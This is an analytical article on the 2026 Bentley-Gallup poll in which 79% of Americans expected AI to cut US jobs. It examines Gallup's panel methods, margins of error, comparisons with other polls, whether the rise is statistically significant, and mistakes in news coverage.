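# Job-loss expectations in the 2026 Bentley-Gallup AI survey

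## The Bentley-Gallup survey and its 2026 results on AI

In a May 2026 poll by Bentley University and the polling company Gallup, 79% of US adults said that artificial intelligence (AI) will reduce the total number of jobs in the United States over the next ten years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share was 73% a year earlier. Only 6% expected AI to increase the number of jobs, according to the news site Semafor. Subtracting these rounded figures leaves about 15% who expected no effect.

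The poll was the 2026 round of the Bentley University-Gallup Business in Society survey, which asks US adults each year what they think of business. Gallup interviewed 3,270 adults between May 4 and May 11, according to *Bentley University* (2026), Gallup's web page for the partnership's results. Most of the questions were not about AI. For example, Gallup asked whether businesses improve people's lives (61% said they do) and whether businesses should take public positions on current events.

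Two other AI results drew attention alongside the one on jobs. In the survey, 39% said that AI does more harm than good, and 27% trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly. Bentley and Gallup released these figures on July 28, 2026. Some coverage misreported them. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* compares the 39% with 31% "in 2023", but the 31% is from 2025.

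### Why a business university pays for a poll

Bentley is a private university near Boston that mainly teaches business. It explained its reasons for the survey in *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Initiative*, an entry on the website of AACSB, the main accrediting body for business schools. Bentley believes businesses can and should do good in the world. It wanted to know whether the public thinks they do, and it wanted executives to act on the answer. A steering committee of Bentley academics and staff leads the project. Bentley and Gallup repeat some questions every year to track trends and develop the rest together around that year's topics.

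The survey first ran in June 2022 under the name Force for Good, and 5,757 adults completed it (Bentley University, 2022). AI became a main topic only in the second wave, in May 2023, so the series on AI and jobs is a year shorter than the survey, with four readings up to 2026.

Bentley uses the results to reach business leaders. It has organized a dinner on the findings for more than a dozen Boston-area chief executives, and panel discussions with the *Boston Globe* and the local chamber of commerce. Its president, E. LaBrent Chrite, wrote in the foreword to the 2025 report (Gallup, 2025) that leaders who understand what Americans want from companies can better handle turbulent times. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) opens with the question of how executives can regain consumers' trust.

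Bentley, the sponsor, has an interest in results that executives and journalists will find worth their time. It has no obvious stake in whether people expect AI to cut jobs. The respondents come from Gallup's own panel, and Bentley's influence is on the choice of questions.

### From a random phone number to a published percentage

Gallup ran the 2022, 2024 and 2025 waves as web surveys of the Gallup Panel, a standing group of about 100,000 US adults, and its article on the 2026 results again refers readers to the Panel's methods. To produce a figure like 79%, Gallup recruits people to the Panel, invites some of them to take a particular survey, collects their answers and weights those answers to match the adult population.

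Gallup began recruiting members for its Panel in 2004. It dials landline and cellphone numbers at random and writes to randomly chosen postal addresses. People can join only by invitation, and those who join by mail need a single-use ID, according to Gallup's FAQ on the Panel (Gallup, 2022). Random recruitment is the main difference from the opt-in panels behind many cheaper polls, whose members may have clicked on an advertisement or signed up to earn money. It lets Gallup calculate how likely each person was to end up in the Panel, which it needs later for the weights. Gallup points out that this probability is unknown for opt-in panels.

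The weakness of random recruitment is that most people decline. Gallup put its typical recruitment rate at about 10% in 2022. *Recruiting Probability Samples for a Multi-Mode Research Panel* (Rao, Kaminska and McCutcheon, 2010) described how falling response rates in telephone surveys were already affecting the Panel, and reported an experiment with mail and telephone recruitment that aimed to find a remedy.

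Gallup usually draws a stratified sample for each survey, sorting Panel members into demographic groups and inviting more people from the groups that tend not to reply. About 40% of those invited complete a typical 15-minute survey that stays open for a week. If that rate held in May 2026, Gallup sent roughly 8,000 invitations to get its 3,270 interviews.

Multiplying the two rates, 10% and 40%, gives 4%, so about four of every 100 people Gallup might have heard from end up in the data. The true number is somewhat lower because members also leave the Panel over time. This is low but not unusual. AP-NORC (2026), the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, reported an equivalent figure of 6.6% for its own survey that same May, based on a recruitment rate of 24.9% and a completion rate of 26.4%.

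A low response rate biases a poll only if the people who answer differ on the question from the people who don't. If they do differ, a very low rate means that nearly all of the difference ends up in the result. Suppose that, after all of Gallup's corrections, the 96% who did not respond were five points less likely than respondents to expect job losses. The true figure would then be about 74% instead of 79%. For it to fall below half, nonrespondents would have to differ by some 30 points, which is hard to believe for a question of this kind. An error of a few points is quite possible, though, and could not be detected from the published data.

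The web format also leaves out some people. Gallup can reach about 80,000 of its 100,000 members by email; the others need a letter or a phone call. Gallup warns that the offline population is especially important when a survey's topic may be related to internet use, as AI is. If a fifth of adults were out of reach and only 69% of them expected job losses, compared with 79% of everyone else, the figure for all adults would be 77%, which gives a rough limit on the effect.

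Respondents have agreed to complete Gallup surveys regularly, and some weeks they receive several invitations, according to Gallup's *Frequently Asked Questions* for members. They earn points for gift cards or donations, at 100 points to the dollar, and the average payment in 2022 was around $5 a survey. Repeated interviewing can change how people respond, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. A member who answered questions about AI last winter may have paid more attention to the subject since, and so may hold a firmer view than someone who has never taken a poll. Another may have learned to click through quickly. It is unclear whether either change would affect answers to the jobs question, or in which direction. Gallup recruits new members throughout the year, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

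Gallup weights the responses as the last step, starting with a base weight for each respondent that reflects their chance of being selected. It then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the US adult population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, using targets from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. The usual technique is raking, in which the statistician adjusts the weights to match one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them.

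The corrections are needed because members under 30, Black and Hispanic members, Spanish speakers and people with a high school education or less leave the Panel more often than others. Gallup pays some of these groups more and sends recruitment letters to households likely to include them, and the weights make up the rest of the shortfall. But weights can correct only for the characteristics on the standard list, which does not include occupation or how much a person uses AI. If people who take surveys also read more news about layoffs than others of the same age, education and region, the weighting will not correct for that difference.

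Each published percentage is the total weight of the people who chose that answer, divided by the total weight of everyone who answered the question. The number of people who expected fewer jobs could therefore be higher or lower than 2,583, which is 79% of the 3,270 respondents.

### Margin of error and design effect

Even if everyone selected took part, a sample of 3,270 people would differ slightly from the country by chance. The margin of error is the range around a percentage that allows for this, and pollsters normally state it at the 95% confidence level. If Gallup repeated the survey many times in the same way, about 95 of every 100 such ranges would contain the figure it would get by interviewing everyone. The margin covers only chance, not the effects of nonresponse, missing offline adults or repeated interviewing. Bentley University's press release on the 2024 wave included the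 usual warning that question wording and practical difficulties can also introduce error or bias.

For a simple random sample, in which every adult has the same chance of selection and everybody answers, the formula is short:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the percentage written as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents, which was 3,007 in the 2025 wave. The margin is widest at p = 0.5, where the formula gives 0.0179, or ±1.8 percentage points. Gallup stated a margin of ±2.8 points for that wave.

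The gap between ±1.8 and ±2.8 comes from the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase a survey's variance compared with a simple random sample of the same size. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin of error, so the design effect is (2.8 / 1.79)², or about 2.5. Gallup also gave a margin of ±1.7 points for percentages near 10% or 90%, which gives about the same design effect.

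Weighting adds variance because it makes the result depend more heavily on some respondents than on others. If young adults made up 20% of the population but only 5% of a sample, each young respondent would have to count four times, while everyone else would count as about 0.84 of a person. The weighted percentages would be right on average, but a few unusual answers from young respondents could shift the total. By the standard approximation, this imbalance alone would multiply the variance by about 1.5. Gallup corrects for six characteristics as well as for unequal chances of selection, and a design effect of 2.5 suggests that its weights are quite uneven.

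The same thing can also be expressed as the effective sample size, which is the number of respondents divided by the design effect. The table compares the Bentley-Gallup waves with two other national panel surveys from 2026, the AP-NORC survey from May and one that the research firm SSRS (2026) carried out in July. The 2024 figures come from Bentley University (2024). The first two columns of numbers are from the pollsters, except for the 2026 margin. The last three are calculated from the first two, for a percentage of 50%.

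| Survey | Respondents | Stated margin | Margin of a simple random sample | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley-Gallup, June 2022 | 5,757 | ±1.9 | ±1.3 | 2.2 | 2,660 |
| Bentley-Gallup, April–May 2024 | 5,835 | ±2.1 | ±1.3 | 2.7 | 2,180 |
| Bentley-Gallup, May 2025 | 3,007 | ±2.8 | ±1.8 | 2.5 | 1,225 |
| Bentley-Gallup, May 2026 | 3,270 | ±2.7 (estimate) | ±1.7 | 2.5 (assumed) | 1,300 |
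| AP-NORC, May 2026 | 1,117 | ±3.8 | ±2.9 | 1.7 | 665 |
| SSRS, July 2026 | 1,031 | ±3.4 | ±3.1 | 1.2 | 830 |

Bentley-Gallup has about three times as many respondents as either the AP-NORC or the SSRS poll, but its estimated effective sample is only twice AP-NORC's and about one and a half times SSRS's. Its sample fell from 5,835 respondents in 2024 to 3,007 in 2025, so the two latest waves are less precise than earlier ones.

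Gallup's summary page for 2026 gives the sample size and dates but no margin of error, so the margin in the 2026 row is based on the assumption that the design effect was the same as in 2025. The survey method hardly changed between the two years. For an answer of 79%, a simple random sample of 3,270 people would have a margin of ±1.4 points. A design effect of 2.5 widens that to ±2.2 points, so allowing for sampling error alone, the share of adults with the job-loss expectation is between about 77% and 81%. Using the lowest or highest design effect from the earlier waves in the table would change the margin only slightly, to ±2.1 or ±2.3 points.

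On the same assumption, the margin of error is about ±1.3 points for the 6% who expected more jobs, ±2.6 for the 39% who thought AI does more harm than good, and ±2.4 for the 27% who trusted businesses with AI. Margins are wider for parts of the sample, such as a single age group, because they include fewer people.

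## What the jobs question measures, and how other polls ask it

In Bentley-Gallup (2025), the report on the 2025 wave, the jobs question reads, "In your opinion, what type of effect will artificial intelligence have on the total ..." Respondents can answer that AI will reduce the number, increase it or have no effect. Gallup compares the 2026 answers directly with earlier ones, so it presumably kept the wording.

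The question covers the whole country rather than respondents' own job, employer or town, and polls regularly find less worry about those. It also covers the total number of jobs, so respondents have to weigh the jobs AI removes against the jobs it creates.

### Net and gross job losses

Suppose one respondent expects AI to remove 10 million US jobs over ten years and create 9 million. That is a net loss of 1 million, or about 0.6% of the country's roughly 160 million jobs. Another expects AI to remove 60 million jobs and create 10 million over the same period, a net loss of 50 million, or nearly a third of all jobs. Both would answer "reduce", and both would count equally toward the 79%.

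If AI removes 10 million jobs and creates 10 million, the correct answer is "no effect", even though millions of people may have had to change occupation, move or accept lower pay. If it creates 11 million, the correct answer is "increase", but the upheaval for people who lose their jobs is the same. Someone among the 6% who expect more jobs could therefore expect more disruption than someone among the 79% who expect fewer.

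The word "effect" is also ambiguous. Strictly, AI's effect on jobs is the difference between the number of jobs with AI and the number there would have been without it. If the total grew from 160 million to 165 million by 2036 but would have reached 168 million without AI, an economist would say that AI reduced the number of jobs by 3 million. Many other people would probably compare 2036 with today, see 5 million more jobs, and say that AI had not reduced the number. Gallup's results do not show which reading respondents used, so it will be hard to check the expectation against employment figures in 2036.

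### How many jobs, how soon, and how sure

Some pollsters have tried to find out how large a loss people expect. *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026), by the survey company Verasight, reports a survey of 1,000 adults from May 13 to 18, just after Gallup finished its interviews. Verasight asked whether they agreed that AI will cause "widespread job losses for American workers" in the next ten years. Sixty-eight percent agreed (26% strongly), 21% were neutral and 11% disagreed. This suggests that most people who expect job losses expect a net loss of more than 0.6%. But people tend to agree with statements pollsters put to them, whatever the subject. "Widespread job losses" also describes a gross loss, and a respondent may expect just as many new jobs.

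Far fewer people choose mass job loss when a pollster offers milder alternatives. Just Capital, a nonprofit that polls the public on how companies should behave, asked in 2026 what was most likely to happen to the workforce over the next two to three years. Respondents could choose large-scale job losses across many industries, fewer entry-level positions, significant job creation, little overall change or "not sure". In January, 30% of the public chose large-scale job losses and another 30% chose fewer entry-level positions, according to Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026). In April, the figures were 30% and 29%, according to its *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026). Just Capital asked about a much shorter period than Verasight did, which could explain much of the difference between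 30% and 68%.

People who expect job losses to begin in 2027 would give the same answer to the Bentley-Gallup question as people who expect them to begin in 2035. In a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), researchers asked about size and timing separately. They first asked whether AI would lead to a major increase in unemployment, then asked those who said yes when they expected it. The survey was completed by 1,026 people between June and October 2024. A similar follow-up would add one question to the Bentley-Gallup survey.

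Gallup also doesn't ask how confident people are. A respondent who thinks a fall in jobs is slightly more likely than not gives the same answer as one who is certain of it. The 79% is the share of people who answered "reduce", which can differ from the probability that the public assigns to job losses. If they were on average 60% sure, and everyone else put the chance of a net loss at 20%, the public's average estimate would be only 52%.

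People can expect fewer jobs without thinking that would be bad. They might expect AI to take over work that nobody wants, or to fill gaps as older workers retire. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked people to rate AI's impact on employment and jobs over the next ten years. The options ran from "very positive" to "very negative", with "equal" in the middle and a separate "not sure".

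### Results from other national polls in 2026

In 2026, several other pollsters asked about AI and the number of jobs in the country. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey of Pew's standing panel. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports telephone interviews from March, and Fox News (2026) polled registered voters in the same week, mostly by telephone. CBS News (2026) commissioned a poll from the polling firm YouGov in May, and YouGov (2026) had already asked about the subject in February in its regular poll with *The Economist*. Berkowitz's *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (2026) reports an October survey of adults that the research firm CivicScience conducted for the news site Axios.

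| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Horizon | Fewer jobs | More jobs | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley-Gallup survey | May 4–11 | 3,270 adults | Total number of US jobs | 10 years | 79% | 6% | No effect: about 15% |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | 3,488 adults | Jobs in the US | 20 years | 71% | 5% | Not much difference: 10%; not sure: 14% |
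| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 adults | Job opportunities for people | None | 70% | 7% | Not much difference: 18%; don't know or no answer: 5% |
| CBS News | May 13–15 | 2,064 adults | Jobs available in the US | None | 65% | 18% | No effect: 17% |
| YouGov | February 13–16 | US adults | Jobs available in the US | None stated | 63% | 7% | No effect: 12%; remainder: about 18% |
| Fox News | March 20–23 | 1,001 registered voters | Whether AI will create or eliminate more US jobs | 5 years | 59% | 7% | Too soon to say: 34% |
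| Axios-CivicScience | October 1–26 | Over 7,300 adults | Whether AI will create more jobs | None stated | Not given | Not given | Net score: −30.4 |

Every poll that reports each answer separately found that a majority expected fewer jobs, and in nearly all of them only 5% to 7% expected more. The majority ranged from 59% to 79%, with the Bentley-Gallup survey the highest. Sampling error can't explain that range. The CBS News poll began two days after Gallup finished, and the share expecting fewer jobs was 14 points lower, but the combined margin of error for the two polls is only about 3.5 points.

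The Axios-CivicScience figure of −30.4 is the percentage of positive responses to the idea that AI will create more jobs, minus the percentage of negative ones. It is hard to compare with the Bentley-Gallup and Pew results, which would be −73 and −66 if calculated the same way. A net score of about −30 could come from 35% positive and 65% negative responses, or from 10% and 40% with everyone else neutral. A negative response also doesn't necessarily mean that someone expects fewer jobs, since people who expect no change would reject the idea too. A comparison within the CivicScience poll is more useful. The idea that AI will speed up economic growth scored +10, so respondents were more inclined to expect AI to increase growth than to create jobs.

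### Why the shares differ

Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 14% chose it. Without that option, these people would have had to choose something else or skip the question. If they had split the same way as everyone else, Pew's share expecting fewer jobs would have been 83%, which is higher than Gallup's. If none of them had expected fewer jobs, it would have stayed at 71%. The lack of a "not sure" option in Gallup's question could therefore explain anywhere from none to all of the eight-point gap between the two polls.

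In YouGov's February poll, about 18% of respondents chose none of the three main answers, presumably because they were not sure. CBS News lists no "not sure" answer for its May YouGov poll. Compared with February, the share expecting a decrease in jobs was two points higher, the share expecting no effect five points higher, and the share expecting an increase 11 points higher. If opinion otherwise stayed the same, few of the undecided people expected job losses once they had to choose. In that case, dropping "not sure" would have raised Pew's 71% to only about 73%. This is weak evidence that undecided people would not have split like the rest, because the polls were three months apart and interviewed different people.

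Fox News asked whether AI will create or eliminate more jobs "or is it too soon to say", and 34% chose the last option. "Too soon to say" sounds like a considered opinion, which probably makes it more attractive than admitting to being unsure. Fox also had no answer for people who expected no difference, so some of them probably chose "too soon to say". Among the voters who chose a direction, 89% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates.

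The time horizon could also matter, and a longer one could either raise or lower the share of people who predict losses. Someone who thinks the losses will begin in 2033 has no reason to predict them in a five-year question but should answer "reduce" to Gallup's ten-year one. Someone who expects a bad decade followed by a recovery could answer "reduce" for ten years and "not much difference" for twenty. The shares rise from 59% at five years to 79% at ten, then fall to 71% at twenty. But the five-year and twenty-year polls also explicitly let respondents avoid the choice, so the lower shares could be due to that option, the horizon, or both. When a pollster sets no horizon, respondents supply their own, and some may be thinking about next year.

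Neither explanation accounts well for the gap between Gallup and CBS News. Both polls offered the same three answers and no "not sure". CBS left out the time horizon and asked about jobs "available", which may have made some people think of vacancies. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, unlike Gallup's. In the CBS poll, 18% expected an increase, more than twice the share in any other poll in the table, including YouGov's own from February. Some of that 18% may be people who clicked an answer without much thought.

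No experiment appears to have isolated any of these effects. A pollster would need to randomly give each half of a sample a different version of the question, such as one with "not sure" and one without. Gallup could do this in a single wave. With 3,270 respondents and a design effect of 2.5, it could detect a difference of about five points between the halves.

Because pollsters word the question differently, changes within one pollster's series are more informative than differences between pollsters. In Pew's polls, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, with the largest increase among adults under 30. Quinnipiac University found a much faster rise, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share expecting more job opportunities fell from 13% to 7%. Two series that began later hardly changed. Fox News found 58% in November 2025 and 59% in March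 2026, and YouGov found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026. These polls support Gallup's finding that the expectation has become more common. Much of the increase may have come before the fall of 2025, although the differences in wording make the timing uncertain.

### Just Capital's finding of growing optimism

Just Capital's surveys seem to contradict Gallup's finding of growing pessimism about AI's overall effect. Over roughly the same period, the share of the public who thought AI would be a net positive for society within five years rose from 58% in fall 2025 to 66% in January 2026 and 70% in April.

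Much of the apparent rise comes from a change in the sample. The fall survey covered all adults, but from January, Just Capital surveyed only people who used AI or had some interest in using or learning about it. That excluded about 28% of adults in January and about 20% in April, based on the 80% who qualified. Just Capital warned in its spring report that comparisons with the fall showed only the direction of change, but even the direction is doubtful. If a quarter of the excluded people thought that AI would be a net positive, the share among all adults would have been about 55% in January and 61% in April, compared with 58% in the fall. The two 2026 surveys used the same screening rule, but chance alone could produce a rise of about the size seen between them, from 66% to 70%.

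Just Capital's wording also makes a higher figure more likely, because respondents had to choose between net positive and net negative. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 52% took the middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and only 9% said that it does more good. Even if everyone in the middle had switched to the positive side, the total would have been 61%, still below Just Capital's 70%. Differences in sample and time frame probably account for the rest of the gap. Just Capital asked about the next five years and Gallup about AI today, and someone can think that AI does harm now but will turn out well.

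Some of the smaller increases Just Capital reported are mistakes. Its mid-year report puts the share of the public expecting AI to help worker productivity at 56%, up from 47% in "Spring 2026", but 47% was the fall figure. The spring report gives 60% for January, so the share fell by four points between the two surveys that used the same rule.

In all three surveys, about 58% of Just Capital's respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on unemployment. This differs from Gallup's result only in that the share did not rise. The screening may explain this difference, because people with no interest in AI are probably more pessimistic about its effects, and leaving them out would hide an increase among the public as a whole. The surveys mainly show that people can be hopeful about AI in general and still expect it to eliminate jobs.

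### The same expectation in 2017

Long before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Northeastern-Gallup, a 2018 report by Northeastern University and Gallup, describes a mail survey of 3,297 adults in September and October 2017. When Gallup asked what increased use of AI would do to the number of jobs in the US, 73% said it would eliminate more jobs than it created, 14% said it would create more, and 13% expected no impact.

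The 73% in the 2017 survey is identical to the Bentley-Gallup result for 2025. The two questions don't form a single series, because the 2017 survey went out by mail and set no time horizon. But the 2017 wording explicitly compared jobs eliminated with jobs created, and the majority was just as large. Today's answers are therefore less likely to come mostly from people who think of layoffs and forget about new jobs.

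People polled in 2017 had different technology in mind than people polled in 2026. Gallup defined AI broadly enough in 2017 to include robots. Among respondents who expected a net loss of jobs, 62% thought manufacturing and construction jobs would be among the first to go, 55% named retail and 52% named transportation. Blue-collar workers were more likely than white-collar workers to expect a net loss (82% to 71%). In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, the two groups were almost level, at 73% and 71%.

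Among the 2017 respondents, 73% expected a net loss of jobs, but 74% also expected AI's impact on their own lives in ten years' time to be mostly or very positive. At least 47% must therefore have held both views.

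## Job-loss expectations in the four waves from 2023 to 2026

In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of respondents expecting fewer jobs was 75% in 2023 and 2024, 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026.

| Wave | Field dates | Respondents | Maximum margin of error | Expect fewer jobs | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | May 8–15 | 5,458 | ±1.8 | 75% | No effect: 19%; more jobs: 6% |
| 2024 | April 29–May 6 | 5,835 | ±2.1 | 75% | 25% in total |
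| 2025 | May 5–12 | 3,007 | ±2.8 | 73% | 27% in total |
| 2026 | May 4–11 | 3,270 | ±2.7 (estimate) | 79% | No effect: about 15%; more jobs: 6% |

*Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (Marken and Nicola, 2023) gives the breakdown for the first wave. The totals for 2024 and 2025 are 100% minus the job-loss share.

The share expecting more jobs was 6% in both 2023 and 2026. The share expecting job losses rose by four points over those three years because fewer people expected AI to have no effect. These figures show only net changes, and Gallup doesn't publish how individual respondents changed their answers.

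The share expecting more jobs was probably higher in 2025 than in 2026. Bentley-Gallup put it at 14% among adults under 30 and between 6% and 9% in the other age groups. If under-30s are a fifth of all adults, the overall figure was about 8% to 10%, which leaves 17% to 19% for "no effect". Both shares then fell by roughly two to four points by May 2026.

Pew Research Center's separate series moved in a similar way. *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that the share expecting more jobs was 5% in both 2024 and 2026, while the share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10% and the share who were not sure fell from 16% to 14%. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from about 77% to 83%, a slightly larger increase than in the Bentley-Gallup survey, where it rose from 75% to 79% over the same two years.

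### How Gallup described each wave

In 2023 Gallup presented the result as a sign of pessimism. Marken and Nicola wrote that most Americans thought AI would hurt the job market, and that many people did not know or understand AI well. They suggested that this might explain why so few trusted businesses to use it. In the list of its Bentley research, Gallup summarizes the finding as 75% expecting "fewer job opportunities". This is less precise than the survey question, because the number of openings can fall while the number of jobs grows.

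Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that job-loss expectations were "the same" as a year earlier, but that fewer people saw AI as harmful. Gallup also found that people who knew more about AI were generally less worried about it, and recommended that businesses be more open about how they use it.

Gallup sensibly did not treat the two-point fall to 73% in 2025 as a change. Its report on that wave has the heading "Most still believe AI will cost U.S. jobs" and describes the share as roughly three in four since 2023.

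Gallup first described the expectation as rising in its 2026 article. It reported the figure as "up from 73% in 2025 and 75% before that" but gave no margin of error. Gallup also noted that 70% of people now considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, but that people had not become more comfortable with it. Better-informed people had been less worried in 2024, but this did not mean that people would worry less as they learned more, because the better-informed may have differed in other ways, such as already being keener on technology.

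Gallup described the 2026 results as a reversal "after two years of improving attitudes". Trust in businesses' use of AI did improve in both years, rising from 21% in 2023 to 23% in 2024 and 31% in 2025, but the share expecting job losses fell only in 2025, by two points.

### Testing a change between two waves

Two waves each have sampling error, so the margin of error of one wave doesn't show how much they could differ by chance. The usual test starts from the standard error, which measures how much a percentage would typically vary from sample to sample. A 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors.

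The standard error of a difference between two independent surveys is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors:

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The maximum margin of error for 2025, ±2.8 points, gives a standard error of 2.8 / 1.96, or 1.43 points, for a percentage near 50%. For 73%, that standard error is multiplied by √(0.73 × 0.27) / 0.5, or 0.89, which gives 1.27 points. The same steps give 1.12 points for the 79% in 2026, assuming the same design effect as in 2025.

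The standard error of the difference is therefore √(1.27² + 1.12²), or 1.69 points. A change between 2025 and 2026 must exceed 1.96 times that, or 3.3 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, and the observed rise was six points.

The next table applies the same method to the other pairs of waves, using the design effects implied by the published margins.

| Waves compared | Change in job-loss share | Change needed for significance | Significant? |
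|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 0 points | 2.4 points | No |
| 2024 to 2025 | −2 points | 3.1 points | No |
| 2025 to 2026 | +6 points | 3.3 points | Yes |
| 2024 to 2026 | +4 points | 2.8 points | Yes |
| 2023 to 2026 | +4 points | 2.7 points | Yes |

If opinion had not changed between 2025 and 2026, a gap of six points or more would appear in fewer than one in 2,000 pairs of surveys like these. For the four-point gap between 2024 and 2026, the figure is about one in 170.

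By the same test, the expectation probably rose by between 2.7 and 9.3 points since 2025, and by between 1.2 and 6.8 points since 2024. The size of the increase is therefore much less certain than the fact that there was one.

The change from 2024 to 2026 is statistically significant, exceeding the margin of error for the difference by more than a point, even though the ranges around the two percentages just touch (73.2% to 76.8% in 2024 and 76.8% to 81.2% in 2026). Checking whether the ranges overlap is a common shortcut, but it is too strict because one survey is unlikely to be far too low while the other is far too high.

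### How much depends on the assumptions

The least certain input is the assumed design effect for 2026. It would have to be about 15 to make the six-point rise statistically insignificant, and about 6.5 to do the same for the four-point rise since 2024. In the earlier waves, it ranged from 1.8 to 2.7.

Rounding matters more, because Gallup publishes whole percentages, so 73% could be anything from 72.5% to 73.5%. The six-point rise could be anywhere from five to seven points, and it would be significant across that range. The four-point rise could be as small as three points, just above the 2.8 needed for significance. In that case, a design effect of 2.9 in 2026 would be enough to make it insignificant.

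The formula also assumes that the samples are independent, which may not be entirely true because Gallup draws them all from its Panel. If Gallup had drawn both the 2025 and 2026 respondents at random from the roughly 80,000 members it can reach by email, about 120 people would have answered both surveys. The real number is probably higher because some members reply more often than others.

Overlap between waves makes the test slightly too cautious. People who answer twice tend to give similar answers, so they add less random variation to the difference than two separate groups would. Even if 300 people took part in both waves and their answers were fairly consistent, the change needed for significance would fall only from 3.3 to 3.2 points.

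Picking out the largest change after seeing the results also makes a false positive more likely. Four waves make six possible pairs, so even if opinion never changed, there would be about a 20% chance that at least one pair would look significant. A simple correction, dividing the permitted 5% error rate by six, raises the change needed for significance to about 4.5 points between 2025 and 2026 and 3.8 points between 2024 and 2026. Both rises still exceed these thresholds, though the rise since 2024 does so narrowly and might not if unrounded figures were used.

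Errors that don't come from sampling matter less for changes between waves than for the figures in any one wave, because an error that is the same in every wave cancels out when one figure is subtracted from another. If the people who answer Gallup's surveys are always three points more likely than other adults to expect job losses, every figure is too high, but the changes are still right. The changes would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank, for example if people worried about AI had become more willing to take surveys.

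The rest of the questionnaire changed between waves, and earlier questions can influence later answers. In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked people to compare AI with humans at tasks such as driving and giving medical advice. In 2024 and 2025, it asked how concerned they were about AI in six uses, including hiring. If either set of questions came before the one on jobs, it could have moved the answers a little. The 2023 and 2026 waves both included the task questions, and the share still rose by four points between them.

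The sample also shrank by almost half after 2024, and Gallup might have changed how it chose respondents at the same time. This could affect comparisons with 2023 and 2024, but it matters less for the rise from 2025 to 2026, when the samples were about the same size.

### A rise of six points or four

The six-point rise starts from the lowest reading in the series. If that reading was low partly by chance, some of the rise is a return to normal. For example, if the true share in May 2025 was still 75%, that reading was two points too low, and the real increase by 2026 was about four points.

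The first three waves are consistent with no change in the share of people expecting job losses. If the true share was constant from 2023 to 2025, the best estimate of it is 74.6%, an average of the three waves that gives more weight to the more precise ones. The 2026 figure is 4.4 points higher, with a margin of error of about ±2.4 points.

The dip in 2025 could still have been real. The test shows only that chance could have produced it, and the data are compatible with anything from a five-point fall to a one-point rise. Trust in businesses' use of AI rose eight points in the same wave, so a few people could plausibly also have become less worried about jobs. If so, six points would be the right figure for the change over the year.

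The job-loss expectation was four points higher in 2026 than in 2023 and 2024. In the published figures, it was also six points higher than in 2025, but that comparison is less certain because the 2025 wave is the least precise in the series.

### Why four readings don't establish a trend

The four waves do not show a sustained trend in the share of people who expect job losses. The share was level or slightly down from 2023 to 2025, and the only significant year-to-year change came between 2025 and 2026.

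A straight line fitted to the four readings rises by about 0.9 points a year, but it fits badly. It gives a share of about 76% in 2025, when the survey found 73%, and 77% in 2026, when it found 79%. If the true share had followed a straight line, sampling error would produce a fit this poor less than once in 100 times, treating the rounded figures as exact. A level share followed by a jump fits much better. The jump could be the start of a climb, a single step to a new level, or a reaction to the news that soon fades, and one reading after the change is not enough to tell which.

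Gallup interviewed people for only eight days in each wave, at almost the same time of year, so the season is unlikely to explain the rise. The timing also means the survey can't show when the share rose between May 2025 and May 2026, or whether it was even higher at some point in between.

The 2027 wave should help show whether the 2026 reading was a temporary high or a step to a new level. If the sample size and design stay the same, a fall back to 75% would be large enough to detect and would suggest a temporary high, while a result of 79% would fit a new level. A result of 77% would be hard to interpret because it would not differ significantly from either figure.

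If the share rises by only one point a year from 79%, a comparison with 2026 will probably not reach statistical significance until 2029 or 2030. Larger samples would shorten the wait. In 2023 and 2024, when Gallup interviewed well over 5,000 people, a change of 2.4 points was enough to be significant. Asking the question every few months would show more about how opinion moves than asking it once a year.

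### Mistakes in press accounts

The news site Harici makes several mistakes about the survey's history. The most serious is its claim that 31% of Americans said in 2023 that AI does more harm than good. The share was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 2025, and 39% in 2026.

Concern about harm had returned almost exactly to its 2023 level. Giving the 31% the wrong date makes it look as if concern had grown over three years to a new high. Semafor dated the figure correctly, to the previous year. The share expecting job losses, by contrast, is at its highest level in the series, four points above 2023.

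Attitudes toward AI cooled in 2026, according to Gallup's article, and answers about jobs and harm changed more between 2025 and 2026 than they had the year before. Harici also wrote that attitudes "stabilized" in 2026 after two years of optimism, but "stabilized" doesn't fit these changes, and "optimism" is too strong for the earlier period. Even in 2025, when attitudes were most favorable, only 12% thought AI did more good than harm (Harici gives 11%), and 73% expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

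Another error concerns people who do not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly. Harici puts them at 31% in 2026 and says this is not a significant drop from 2023. The 2023 figure was 38%, and by the test above, a seven-point drop is more than twice the size needed for significance. The three-point rise from 28% in 2025, however, is within sampling error.

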